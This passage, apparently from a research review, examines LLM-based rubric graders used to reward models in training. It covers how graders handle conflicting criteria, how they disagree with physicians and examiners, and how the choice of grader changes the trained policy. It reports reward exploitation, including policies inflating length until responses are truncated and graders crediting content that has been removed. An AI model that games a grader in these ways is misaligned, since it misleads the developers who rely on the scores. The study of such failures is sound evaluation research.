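The test assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another at some fixed rate, but not every rubric works that way. A rubric might reject any response that tells a patient to double her dose, however good the rest of it is, or give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions between criteria need their own rules. Their tests also compare responses in pairs, whereas GRPO needs a score for each response.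 But a grader that gives one response 7 out of 10 and the other 6 has also ranked them, and it has no obvious way to defer when it must give a mark out of ten. The problem is most pressing under implicit aggregation, since numerical weights settle such conflicts before grading begins.

### Whether graders defer when told to

TradeoffBench, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues built on this account, uses tasks simple enough for a program to verify every criterion. One task is to say which of 66 and 11 is larger. The five criteria are a correct answer, two supporting facts, a required format, a word limit and the use of a particular word. Each of the 700 tasks has four responses, which form six pairs, for a total of 4,200. One response dominates in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal in 289, and the criteria conflict in the other 1,345.

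In the main test, the grader receives a list of five entries instead of the responses themselves. Each entry reports that only response A meets a criterion, that only response B does, or that the two are tied. If only A gives the supporting facts and only B keeps to the word limit, the list has one entry favoring each response and three ties. The instructions tell the grader to name the dominant response, to report equality when every entry is a tie, and to answer "underdetermined" in a conflict. They forbid it to infer weights or priorities or to take a majority vote. Naming a winner in a conflict therefore counts as a grader error in this test.

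Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without letting them reason first. All six answered every dominance and equality case correctly, so they could read the list and apply most of the rule. But they still named winners when the criteria conflicted. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B to see whether each grader would choose the same response.

| Grader | Winners named in 1,345 conflicts | Same response chosen after the swap | Whichever response was labelled A chosen both times |
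|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 | 0 |

Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices, about a quarter, stayed the same when the two responses swapped positions. All 577 favored the response that was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade majority voting. In the 518 conflicts where the two responses were ahead on equal numbers of criteria, no grader chose the same response in both orders. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the response ahead on more criteria was also labelled A, so its choices depended on both the count and the position.

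The majority pattern is not evidence of a set of values, because the list contained no criterion names and so did not show whether a choice favored correctness over brevity or the reverse. Counting criteria weights them equally, but it requires no judgment about what they stand for. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the graders were following one position in the list, and found that no position matched more than 441 of the 577 choices.

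The same six models named winners far more often when an ordinary prompt showed them the responses and asked which was better overall, with a tie allowed. They named a winner between 96.6% and 100% of the time on 849 of the conflicts. The prompt didn't tell them to defer, so these verdicts are discretion rather than error. In a separate set of tasks, Pan and colleagues looked for one set of weights that would reproduce all of a grader's choices in conflicts like these, which would give developers a steady trade-off rule to inspect. They found no such set for any grader, and even the best-fitting weights failed to account for between 12.6% and 32.0% of the choices, depending on the grader.

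Letting models reason before they answer almost eliminated the errors on the lists. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B on all 243 possible lists of five entries, 180 of which are conflicts. They presented each list in three formats, in both orders and with three random seeds. With reasoning turned on, the models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and got every control right. Qwen3-8B made one of the two errors by overlooking an entry, and EXAONE-4.0-32B made the other when it recognised a four-to-one conflict but chose the majority anyway.

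With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79.0% of conflicts when the list's entries were words, 28.3% when they were +1s and −1s, and 7.8% when they were rows of a table. The information was the same in all three formats, so the high rates in the main test partly reflect how the researchers wrote the list.

### Raw responses and no trade-off rule

A grader used in training must read and score the responses itself, usually without being told to defer. Pan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol, the only hosted frontier model in their study, the full text of 200 TradeoffBench conflicts in both orders (400 presentations). When the prompt included the rule about deferring, GPT-6.1-sol followed it every time. Two smaller models with reasoning turned on did less well from the full text. Qwen3-8B named a winner instead of deferring in 84 of the 400 presentations, and Qwen3.8-27B did so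 in 31.

The researchers then removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare the responses on each criterion and give an overall assessment, with the option of calling the pair underdetermined. It chose that option in 220 presentations, called the responses equal in 4 and named a winner in 176. How often it named a winner depended heavily on how the criteria divided between the responses.

| Criteria favouring each response | Presentations | Winner named |
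|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

Whenever one response was ahead on more criteria and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it named that response. Its choices were also much steadier than those of the smaller graders. It named the same winner in both orders for 73 of the 200 pairs, named a winner in only one order for 30, and never switched from one response to the other. It seems to consistently count criteria to choose a winner, a method the rubric neither requires nor forbids.

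In 119 of the 176 verdicts, GPT-6.1-sol did not state the premise it needed. Of these, 52 contained only the criterion scores and a verdict, 46 described how the responses did on the criteria, and 21 expressed an overall preference without saying why it followed. Another 52 verdicts stated a premise, most often that one response won on more criteria, and 5 were ambiguous. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, so the grader might have stated the missing premises if the prompt had required them.

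Word limits and required tokens are also poor stand-ins for the qualities people care about. MultiPref, a dataset of real requests and responses, is closer to ordinary grading. Four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also say which they prefer overall. Pan and colleagues used the 73 pairs on which all four raters agreed about which response, if either, was ahead on each criterion. When given no trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict in 37 presentations and named a winner in 36 of them. It stated a premise for its choice in 29 of those 36 cases, left it out in 6 and was ambiguous in one. It therefore omitted the premise much less often than on the synthetic tasks, although the sample is small.

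The raters' choices suggest that these conflicts had no single right answer. The criteria conflicted in 23 of the 73 pairs, according to the raters' judgments on each criterion. In 7 of those 23, raters who agreed on which response each criterion favored still preferred opposite responses overall. In 4 of the 7, this included raters who had also given the same strength of preference on each criterion.

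Telling graders to defer had a less obvious effect on these 23 pairs. GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner after reporting a conflict, but it still named one in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and Qwen3.8-27B named one in 35 of 46. Whenever either grader named a winner, it had scored that response higher on at least one criterion and lower on none, so the verdict followed the rule. For example, if people find A more helpful and B more truthful, a grader that scores the two as equally truthful can name A without making a trade-off. The disagreement is then about the truthfulness score instead of the overall verdict. That score is an error if B is plainly more truthful, but otherwise it may be a borderline judgment. Checking whether the winner follows from the scores would not reveal the disagreement in either case.

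### Declaring the premise and checking it against people

Pan and colleagues propose a remedy called identified-first evaluation. A program uses the criterion scores to determine whether the rubric supports a winner. If it doesn't, the evaluator can leave the pair undecided or add a trade-off rule. When the evaluator adds a rule, the record shows that the winner depends on it. The evaluator separately measures how often the winners match the preferences of the people whose judgment the evaluation is meant to represent.

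A person or a model must supply the added rule. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes a method in which a model compares the criteria two at a time and decides which is more important for the prompt, or that neither is. These comparisons set the weights before grading starts. The trade-off is then on record and the same for every response to the prompt, which is better than leaving it to each verdict. But a model has still chosen the trade-off, and its choice may not reflect the rubric author's priorities any better than the grader's would.

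Pan and colleagues tested the effect of an added rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared responses on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. The criteria were task performance, communication style, how fluid the interaction was, and trust, ethics and safety. No model did any grading, so grader error could not affect the result. With Pareto dominance alone, the rubric decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then added the rule that each criterion must carry between 0.20 and 0.40 of the weight. This settles conflicts of three criteria against one, because the three together carry at least 0.60 and the other carries at most 0.40.

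The added rule decided another 756 comparisons, raising coverage by 2.5 percentage points. Where people had an overall preference, the newly decided winners contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for winners that Pareto dominance had already decided. Siding with three criteria against one therefore matched people's choices about 96% of the time, which partly supports graders that count criteria. A majority verdict may predict people's preferences well even though the rubric doesn't entail it, so measuring only agreement with people would not reveal that the grader had added a premise.

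The bounds on the weights can also express priorities. In another version, Pan and colleagues let trust, ethics and safety carry up to 0.55 of the weight and limited each of the other criteria to 0.40. If safety alone favours one response, the other response's lead can now fall to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the rule picks no winner. This version left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided and reduced the number of wrong winners from 224 to 210. Such bounds let a developer specify that three minor advantages shouldn't automatically outweigh a safety problem, without choosing exact weights.

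People who can't state such bounds might still reveal them through their choices. Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier conflicts from each of 80 MultiPref raters and kept only the weightings consistent with the rater's preferences. At least one weighting remained for 78 raters. Applying the remaining weightings to later comparisons decided 110 extra cases. The rater had a preference in 106 of these, and the result contradicted it in 16 (15.1%). Four choices are evidently too few to determine how someone will resolve the next conflict, and for some people no fixed set of weights may do so.

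The largest disagreement came from changing whose criterion scores were used. Pan and colleagues applied Pareto dominance to each MultiPref rater's own scores and compared the winner with that rater's overall preference. They then repeated the calculation with the average scores of the other three raters. Disagreement rose from 0.6% to 28.8% on the 2,707 comparisons where both versions picked a winner and the rater had a preference. Averaging didn't cause the increase, because using only one other rater's scores gave a similar rate, 29.9%, on a slightly smaller set.

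The 0.6% figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because each rater supplied both the criterion scores and the overall preference and may have adjusted one to fit the other. In any case, a model grader is always in the position of the other rater. A developer can calculate the winner correctly and still contradict the intended person more than a quarter of the time, because that person would have scored the criteria differently.

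Separating scoring from choosing the winner does not seem to improve the scores. When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-sol only for criterion scores and had a program determine the winner, the scores agreed with a human rater's 62.6% of the time. When the model also chose the winner, agreement was 63.8%, a difference too small to matter in a sample of 120 pairs. Identified-first evaluation can reveal that a winner depends on an undeclared premise, but the criterion scores must still be checked another way.

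### Which values graders favour

Refusals help test whether a grader would put safety before helpfulness, which counting criteria doesn't show. A model that refuses a request for ethical reasons gives up helpfulness to avoid harm. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how model graders and human users judge refusals that cite possible harm and refusals that cite a technical limit, such as a lack of current data. Graders rated the ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but there was no such gap for the technical ones. Both kinds leave the user without an answer, so the graders appear to have given extra credit for the stated reason. The graders aren't necessarily wrong, since users may give too little weight to harm to other people.

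Written instructions may not override a leaning of this kind. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on 13 graders by changing the definition of safety in the prompt. One altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On a set of prompts in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5% on average.

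These are grader errors, since the policy was explicit, but they suggest what graders fall back on when a policy is missing. Alloula and colleagues found that accuracy under their standard policy was nearly the same whether or not the prompt included it. The graders had evidently learned a similar boundary in training and applied it even without the policy. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2, the graders followed the changes more than twice as often. So they could understand the definitions, and the word "safe" seems to have been part of the reason they had followed them less often.

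Graders can still follow some instructions about values. In one version of the MultiPref test, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the human scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and told it to defer in conflicts. It deferred in all 46 presentations, although the criteria had familiar names. GPT-6.1-sol only had to combine scores that people had already given, whereas Alloula's graders had to decide for themselves whether a text was unsafe. A grader may follow a stated trade-off rule faithfully even if its training influences the scores it applies the rule to.

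More is known about how models rank values when they answer requests than when they grade. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Claude 4 Opus identified the values in the answers, so these profiles depend partly on how it classified them.

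A model may not grade by the same priorities it follows when answering requests, so its grading needs separate tests. A suitable experiment would have it grade the same two responses under instructions that change which value comes first, then under instructions that give no priority. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses part of this design for models that answer requests. It pairs values such as harmlessness and helpfulness, or privacy and autonomy, and changes the priority in the system prompt while keeping the user's request the same.

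Zhang and colleagues also used models as graders. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave, and asked whether responses complied with it. Pairs of graders agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of 5,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had built the requests to provoke conflicts, so routine requests would probably produce more agreement.

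In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, which lets an assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because the Model Spec also lets users have their own material transformed. The verdict depended on which passage the grader applied. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the document, not to oversight.

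Claude 4 Sonnet flagged responses at the highest rate of the three graders, but it was not the strictest in every case. It objected to a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, while o3 accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false. When a response explained how banks assess loan applications, o3 objected to the missing disclaimer about financial advice and Claude 4 Sonnet did not. A developer could not have predicted from the flag rates alone which grader would object to each response.

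## Comparisons with human graders on borderline criteria

HealthBench's developers had physicians judge whether responses met its criteria, usually with two physicians per case. A case is one response judged on one of 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

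Agreement on the other 77.5% of cases is only modestly better than chance. About 77% of cases passed, and two people who each answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases.

Comparisons between model graders and physicians have to account for the fact that physicians answered "met" much more often than "not met". HealthBench uses macro F1, which scores the two verdicts separately and averages the scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A grader that always answered "met" would match about 77% of the physicians' judgments but have a macro F1 of only about 0.43. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers reported the same range, 55% to 75%, for agreement between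 physicians and for agreement between physicians and models.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement limits how well any grader can score, since no grader can match two people who contradict each other. A later test suggests this is only part of the explanation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five newer graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 799 HealthBench cases, leaving out ties between physicians. Since 94.1% of HealthBench's cases have exactly two physicians, this removes nearly all the disputed ones. The graders still reached a macro F1 of only 0.619 to 0.689, depending on how the prompt presented the criterion. They also disagreed a good deal with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.375.

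Han and Kim ran the graders at low reasoning settings, which may explain some of the shortfall. Removing the disputed cases also makes "not met" verdicts rarer, so a high macro F1 is harder to reach. But when a grader contradicts a verdict that two physicians agree on, the reason is more likely to be error than discretion.

### What physicians disagree about

Borgohain and Mariathas used a simple model to find out where the variation in the physicians' verdicts comes from:

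$$y = \mu + u_{\text{physician}} + v_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", $\mu$ is the overall average, $u$ is the physician's leniency, $v$ is how easily responses meet the criterion, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%.

Physicians' leniency explained little of the variance, so the disagreement didn't come from a few harsh or generous physicians. Dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share of the variance is mostly due to responses meeting some criteria more often than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether physicians disagreed, instead of what they answered, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

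They interpret the large remaining variance as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, together with inconsistency within each physician. That probably overstates the disagreement, because the model has no term for the response itself, so the remaining variance also includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised. With two physicians per case, half the disagreement rate estimates the variance within cases. This is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or roughly 60%, which is still far more than differences in physicians' leniency explain.

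Some of this variation may come from inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences in interpretation from verdicts that a physician might have reversed the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions and repeated their own diagnosis of borderline atypical samples only 53% of the time.

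Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. In a subset of the data, physicians had labelled each prompt by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Disagreement was 28.0% where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.4% where only the medical evidence was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The blood-pressure example suggests why. The patient hasn't said which tablet she takes, so one physician may be thinking of a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly and another of a safer one. They will then judge "alarms the reader needlessly" differently. If the medical evidence is uncertain, both physicians may expect the response to say so.

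Even so, these labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and value-laden wording in the criterion explained 1.2%. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputed cases from features such as response length and criterion wording. Their best result was 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Thirty-four criteria are a small sample, but a developer probably can't find most borderline cases by reading the text beforehand. Disputes seem to depend on how a criterion applies to a particular response.

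### Levels with unwritten meanings

Many rubrics use levels instead of yes-or-no criteria, and people who rate regularly may develop shared ideas about what each level means. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared human ratings with those of three LLM graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The 5,003 judgments came from seven public benchmarks, which they divided into nine sets. Seven of the sets used levels.

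On all seven, Jev and the three language models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table shows four of the seven. Agreement is measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores.

| Material | Graders with each other | Graders with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
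|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Answers to readers' questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in persona-based chats | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. The gap was widest on the learner essays, where 36.3% of the human ratings were at levels 4 and 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from any of these graders.

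Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the criterion texts didn't mention. For example, the top level for grammar was labeled "native-like". Someone used to marking learners' essays might award it to a fluent essay with a few slips, while a grader that takes the label literally would give a lower rating. If so, the grader rated the essay low because it lacked information that the raters had, not because it misapplied the text.

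Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, since they inferred the conventions from the graders' misses and never tested whether supplying them would help. They leave several other causes open:

- All the graders may read criteria too literally.
- They may share assumptions from similar training data.
- They may be reluctant to award top levels.
- Where the raters themselves disagreed, that disagreement may account for the misses.

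The researchers' method may also have contributed to the gap. Almost half the essay labels fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. The graders also read the researchers' own versions of the rubrics, so on some sets a convention that seemed unwritten may have been in the raters' original instructions.

The Decider doesn't fit this account. It read the same text, but in one of its two question formats it gave the labelled level on 51.0% of the essay judgments, almost the same as the 51.4% for a human rater compared with the others. Rao and Callison-Burch don't know why. The Decider was trained on more than 600,000 examples, mostly from a collection of existing datasets, and these may have taught it how people use such scales.

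The language models repeated 96.0% of the wrong answers that Jev gave with the most confidence, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But on the sets with several raters, 62 of the 72 answers were on items where the raters disagreed. Most of these confident "errors" may therefore be borderline verdicts on which the graders agreed.

Agreement with a label can also be high for reasons unrelated to the criterion. In the set of answers to readers' questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the labels. The three language models, which read the answers, matched 65.0% to 71.6%.

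*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by having the same five model graders and three people rate the same items under different rubrics. When the rubric covered task quality, which is relatively objective, agreement between graders and people was 88% as high as agreement between people. Under two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. The graders fell further short of the human level of agreement when the rubric left more to the rater's judgment, though three people can't represent every reasonable way of applying a subjective rubric.

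### One missing section number

The Thai bar-exam answer that received 1, 7 and 8 shows how a single gap in a rubric can lead to such different scores. The question asked whether a seller could demand payment for refrigerators after the buying company's directors changed. The candidate correctly said yes. The model answer relied on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The candidate discussed good faith but cited only Section 1023, which states the general rule, and one other provision.

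Under the official grading regulation, examiners first decide whether the conclusion is correct and then judge the reasoning. For a correct conclusion, unusable reasoning earns 0–1, acceptable reasoning 5–6 and good reasoning 7–8, with further bands between and above these. The regulation doesn't specify how to score an answer that leaves out the decisive section. In one such answer, Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while Examiners B and C thought the answer still contained the substance. Scores for two other answers with the same omission followed much the same pattern.

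| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models rated the reasoning in the first answer as acceptable, a category none of the examiners had chosen, although each model mentioned the missing section in its justification. The examiners had noticed the same omission, so the disagreement was about how much it mattered. The regulation did not specify this, so both the examiners and the models used their discretion in scoring.

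*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* then gave the same answers to 23 more models. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged 5 or more on the three answers, which the study counts as in or near the range of Examiners B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, and it did so on two of the three answers. But "near" is generous, since it groups a grader that calls the reasoning acceptable with examiners who mostly called it good. The safer conclusion is that almost no model applied the strict reading. A panel of three examiners is too small to show whether that reading is rare among examiners.

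On the 12 other answers that all three examiners marked, the examiners were about as consistent (alpha 0.73) as the three models in the table (0.79). Including the three disputed answers lowered the examiners' alpha to 0.36 and the models' to 0.77. The models' overall alpha was higher because they mostly handled the gap in the regulation in a similar way, which does not show that they were more reliable.

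Averaging the examiners' marks would have hidden their disagreement. The mean of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, so a developer who used it as the correct score would have found the three models nearly perfect on the first answer, although no examiner gave it a mark between 2 and 6.

One of the 26 graders, GPT-5.4 Mini, seems to have made an error on these answers. It gave them 7.5 or 8, in or above the band for good reasoning, but described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its justifications. The regulation is hard to interpret in a way that permits both.

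### Credit without evidence

A more systematic way to look for errors is to delete the part of a response that earned credit and then grade the response again. If the grader still gives the credit, a broad reading of the criterion can't justify it.

Fan and Yoon ran such a test on 1,000 responses that graders had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each response, one that kept the general remarks but nothing the criterion required, and one that kept the required content but no general remarks. The researchers then regraded the responses and counted how often a credited criterion kept its credit.

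| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the criteria were clear and the edits clean, the first column should be close to zero. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content removed only 11 percentage points more credit than deleting the general remarks. At GPT-4o-mini's rate, a blood-pressure response that lost "call the doctor who prescribed it" but kept "everyone reacts differently to medicines" would still get credit for contacting the prescriber about four times out of five.

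Some of the retained credit is probably due to loosely worded criteria rather than grader error, and the percentages don't separate the two. The test also relies on GPT-5.5 to decide which sentences a criterion requires, which is what readers dispute when a criterion is borderline. Still, the rates are so high that vague wording would have to be very common to explain them without much grader error.

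Fan and Yoon found signs of the same problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two graders. The model's reward rose, but its scores from three stronger graders on separate test prompts fell. A criterion counted as satisfied only if all three agreed that it was, so part of the fall could reflect responses that had become borderline rather than clearly worse.

Their remedy has the grader give three scores for each criterion. One is for whether the response satisfies the criterion, one for whether it contains the required content and one for whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

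$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

When the required content is absent, a low coverage score limits the credit even if the grader scores satisfaction generously. Removing these evidence checks, along with a related cap on the whole reward, lowered performance by 1.22 points on one medical benchmark and 2.59 on another, though each result comes from a single training run. The formula is less useful for "ring the surgery", because the grader must still decide whether the phrase counts as advice to contact the prescriber.

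### When more than one verdict is acceptable

Developers usually validate a grader against one label per item, often the majority's choice. Guerdan and colleagues show that this label can depend on how raters choose between verdicts they find equally reasonable. Suppose 100 people judge whether "ring the surgery" meets the prescriber criterion. Twenty accept only "met", twenty accept only "not met", and sixty accept either. If everyone must choose one verdict and 90% of the sixty choose "met", then "met" wins 74 to 26. If only 10% of the sixty choose "met", then "not met" wins 74 to 26, although nobody's view of the criterion has changed.

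Their model separates the things that produce the recorded votes:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^{*}$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ contains the share of raters who would accept each combination of verdicts after careful thought. In the example these shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. $E$ describes lapses of attention, $F$ describes how raters pick a single verdict from those they accept, and $O$ is the resulting split of votes. With no lapses, changing the 90% in $F$ to 10% reverses $O$. Quite different opinions could also produce the same 74 to 26 split, such as 74 people who accept only "met" and 26 who accept only "not met".

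Forced choices alone therefore can't show whether a grader in the minority made an error. It would help to let raters tick every verdict they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option if raters were told to use it whenever both verdicts are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as graders of toxic language. The grader they selected using standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several acceptable ratings. That figure comes from one task, and the performance measure assumes their view of what makes a good grader.

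Like any set of forced choices, HealthBench's labels don't show how certain each physician was. When one physician answers "met" and the other "not met", each may be certain, or both may think the case could go either way. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's label instead of reducing the labels to one correct answer. A developer could then at least tell whether a grader disagreed with both physicians or only one.

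Averaging human labels can also make a model grader look better than it is, because an average smooths out individual differences and is easier to match than a single person's labels. Under the task-quality rubric in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, graders appeared to do better than people when the paper compared each grader with the average of three raters but compared the raters with one another. The advantage disappeared when graders and people were compared with the same standard.

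Choosing a grader by its agreement with people favours some interpretations of the rubric over others. On the Thai answers, a grader that shared Examiner A's strict reading would have agreed poorly with the panel's average, and a developer would probably have rejected it for one closer to B and C. The developer might well want the lenient reading, but would have adopted it without anyone considering the choice.

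Accepting several verdicts on a borderline criterion avoids penalising either reading of it, but doesn't settle which reading the grader should use. A strict grader and a lenient one could both pass validation on "ring the surgery" and still train the policy differently.

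## Experiments that keep the rubric and change the grader

Training the same model on the same prompts and rubrics, but with a different grader each time, shows how much the result depends on the grader. If the rubrics fully determined the objective, any competent grader should produce much the same policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Judging the Judges* with five graders, using the medical and scientific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

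The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with four billion parameters and no instruction training. Each training run took 100 steps of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt. The graders used implicit aggregation. Their prompt listed the criteria without weights or labels such as "Essential", and each grader returned one overall mark without an explanation, so the graders had wide discretion.

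GPT-4o-mini, one of the five training graders, then scored the medical policies on 3,931 English HealthBench prompts. Liu and colleagues later rescored most of the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The length figures in the table come from a separate test on 1,000 prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens, or about 4,000 characters. Dashes mark figures that Liu and colleagues do not report.

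| Training grader | HealthBench, scored by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Mean length (characters) | Responses that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
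| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

Training improved the model under every grader, but the gain under GPT-4o-mini (8.2 points) was about twice the gain under Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.9 points).

Part of GPT-4o-mini's success as a training grader came from also scoring the policy trained on its grades. When GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring instead, that policy lost 3.1 points, while the one trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's grades lost only 0.7. The two had been tied for first, but the DeepSeek-trained policy now had a clear lead. The spread between the best and worst graders stayed about as wide. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a similar check on 81 prompts. The training grader gave 21 perfect scores before training and 30 after. An independent grader, which scored fresh responses, gave 25 before and 26 after.

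Liu and colleagues tested the science policies on half of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so no grader's preferences could affect the evaluation. Average accuracy over five training runs ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% across graders. DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly the best grader for medicine, produced the worst of these policies. But the science result is fragile. When they tested one trained policy per grader with the answer options shuffled ten times, accuracy ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The untrained model scored 37.0%.

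### Different strengths and different lengths

Policies with similar total scores on HealthBench can have different strengths. Among the three graders that Liu and colleagues compared by theme, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the best policy for communication, emergency referrals, seeking context and global health, while GPT-4o-mini produced the best one for complex responses, data tasks and expressing uncertainty.

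The policies differed more in some of the finer categories. On prompts where the situation might or might not be an emergency, the policy trained with DeepSeek scored 17.5 points higher than the untrained model, and the one trained with Gemini scored 6.9 points higher. On prompts that described a definite emergency, all five policies scored lower than the untrained model, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. These categories contain fewer than 200 prompts each, so the figures are rough. Because the loss on definite emergencies occurred with every grader, it suggests a problem with the rubrics or the training.

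The graders also differed in how much they encouraged long responses. When the policy was trained with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, 97% of its responses hit the length cap. The cap cut them off, so the policy scored 0.208 on the 1,000 prompts, below the untrained model's 0.266. It had scored 0.322 on the full set with a much higher cap. Developers would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about this grader depending on whether they wanted short answers.

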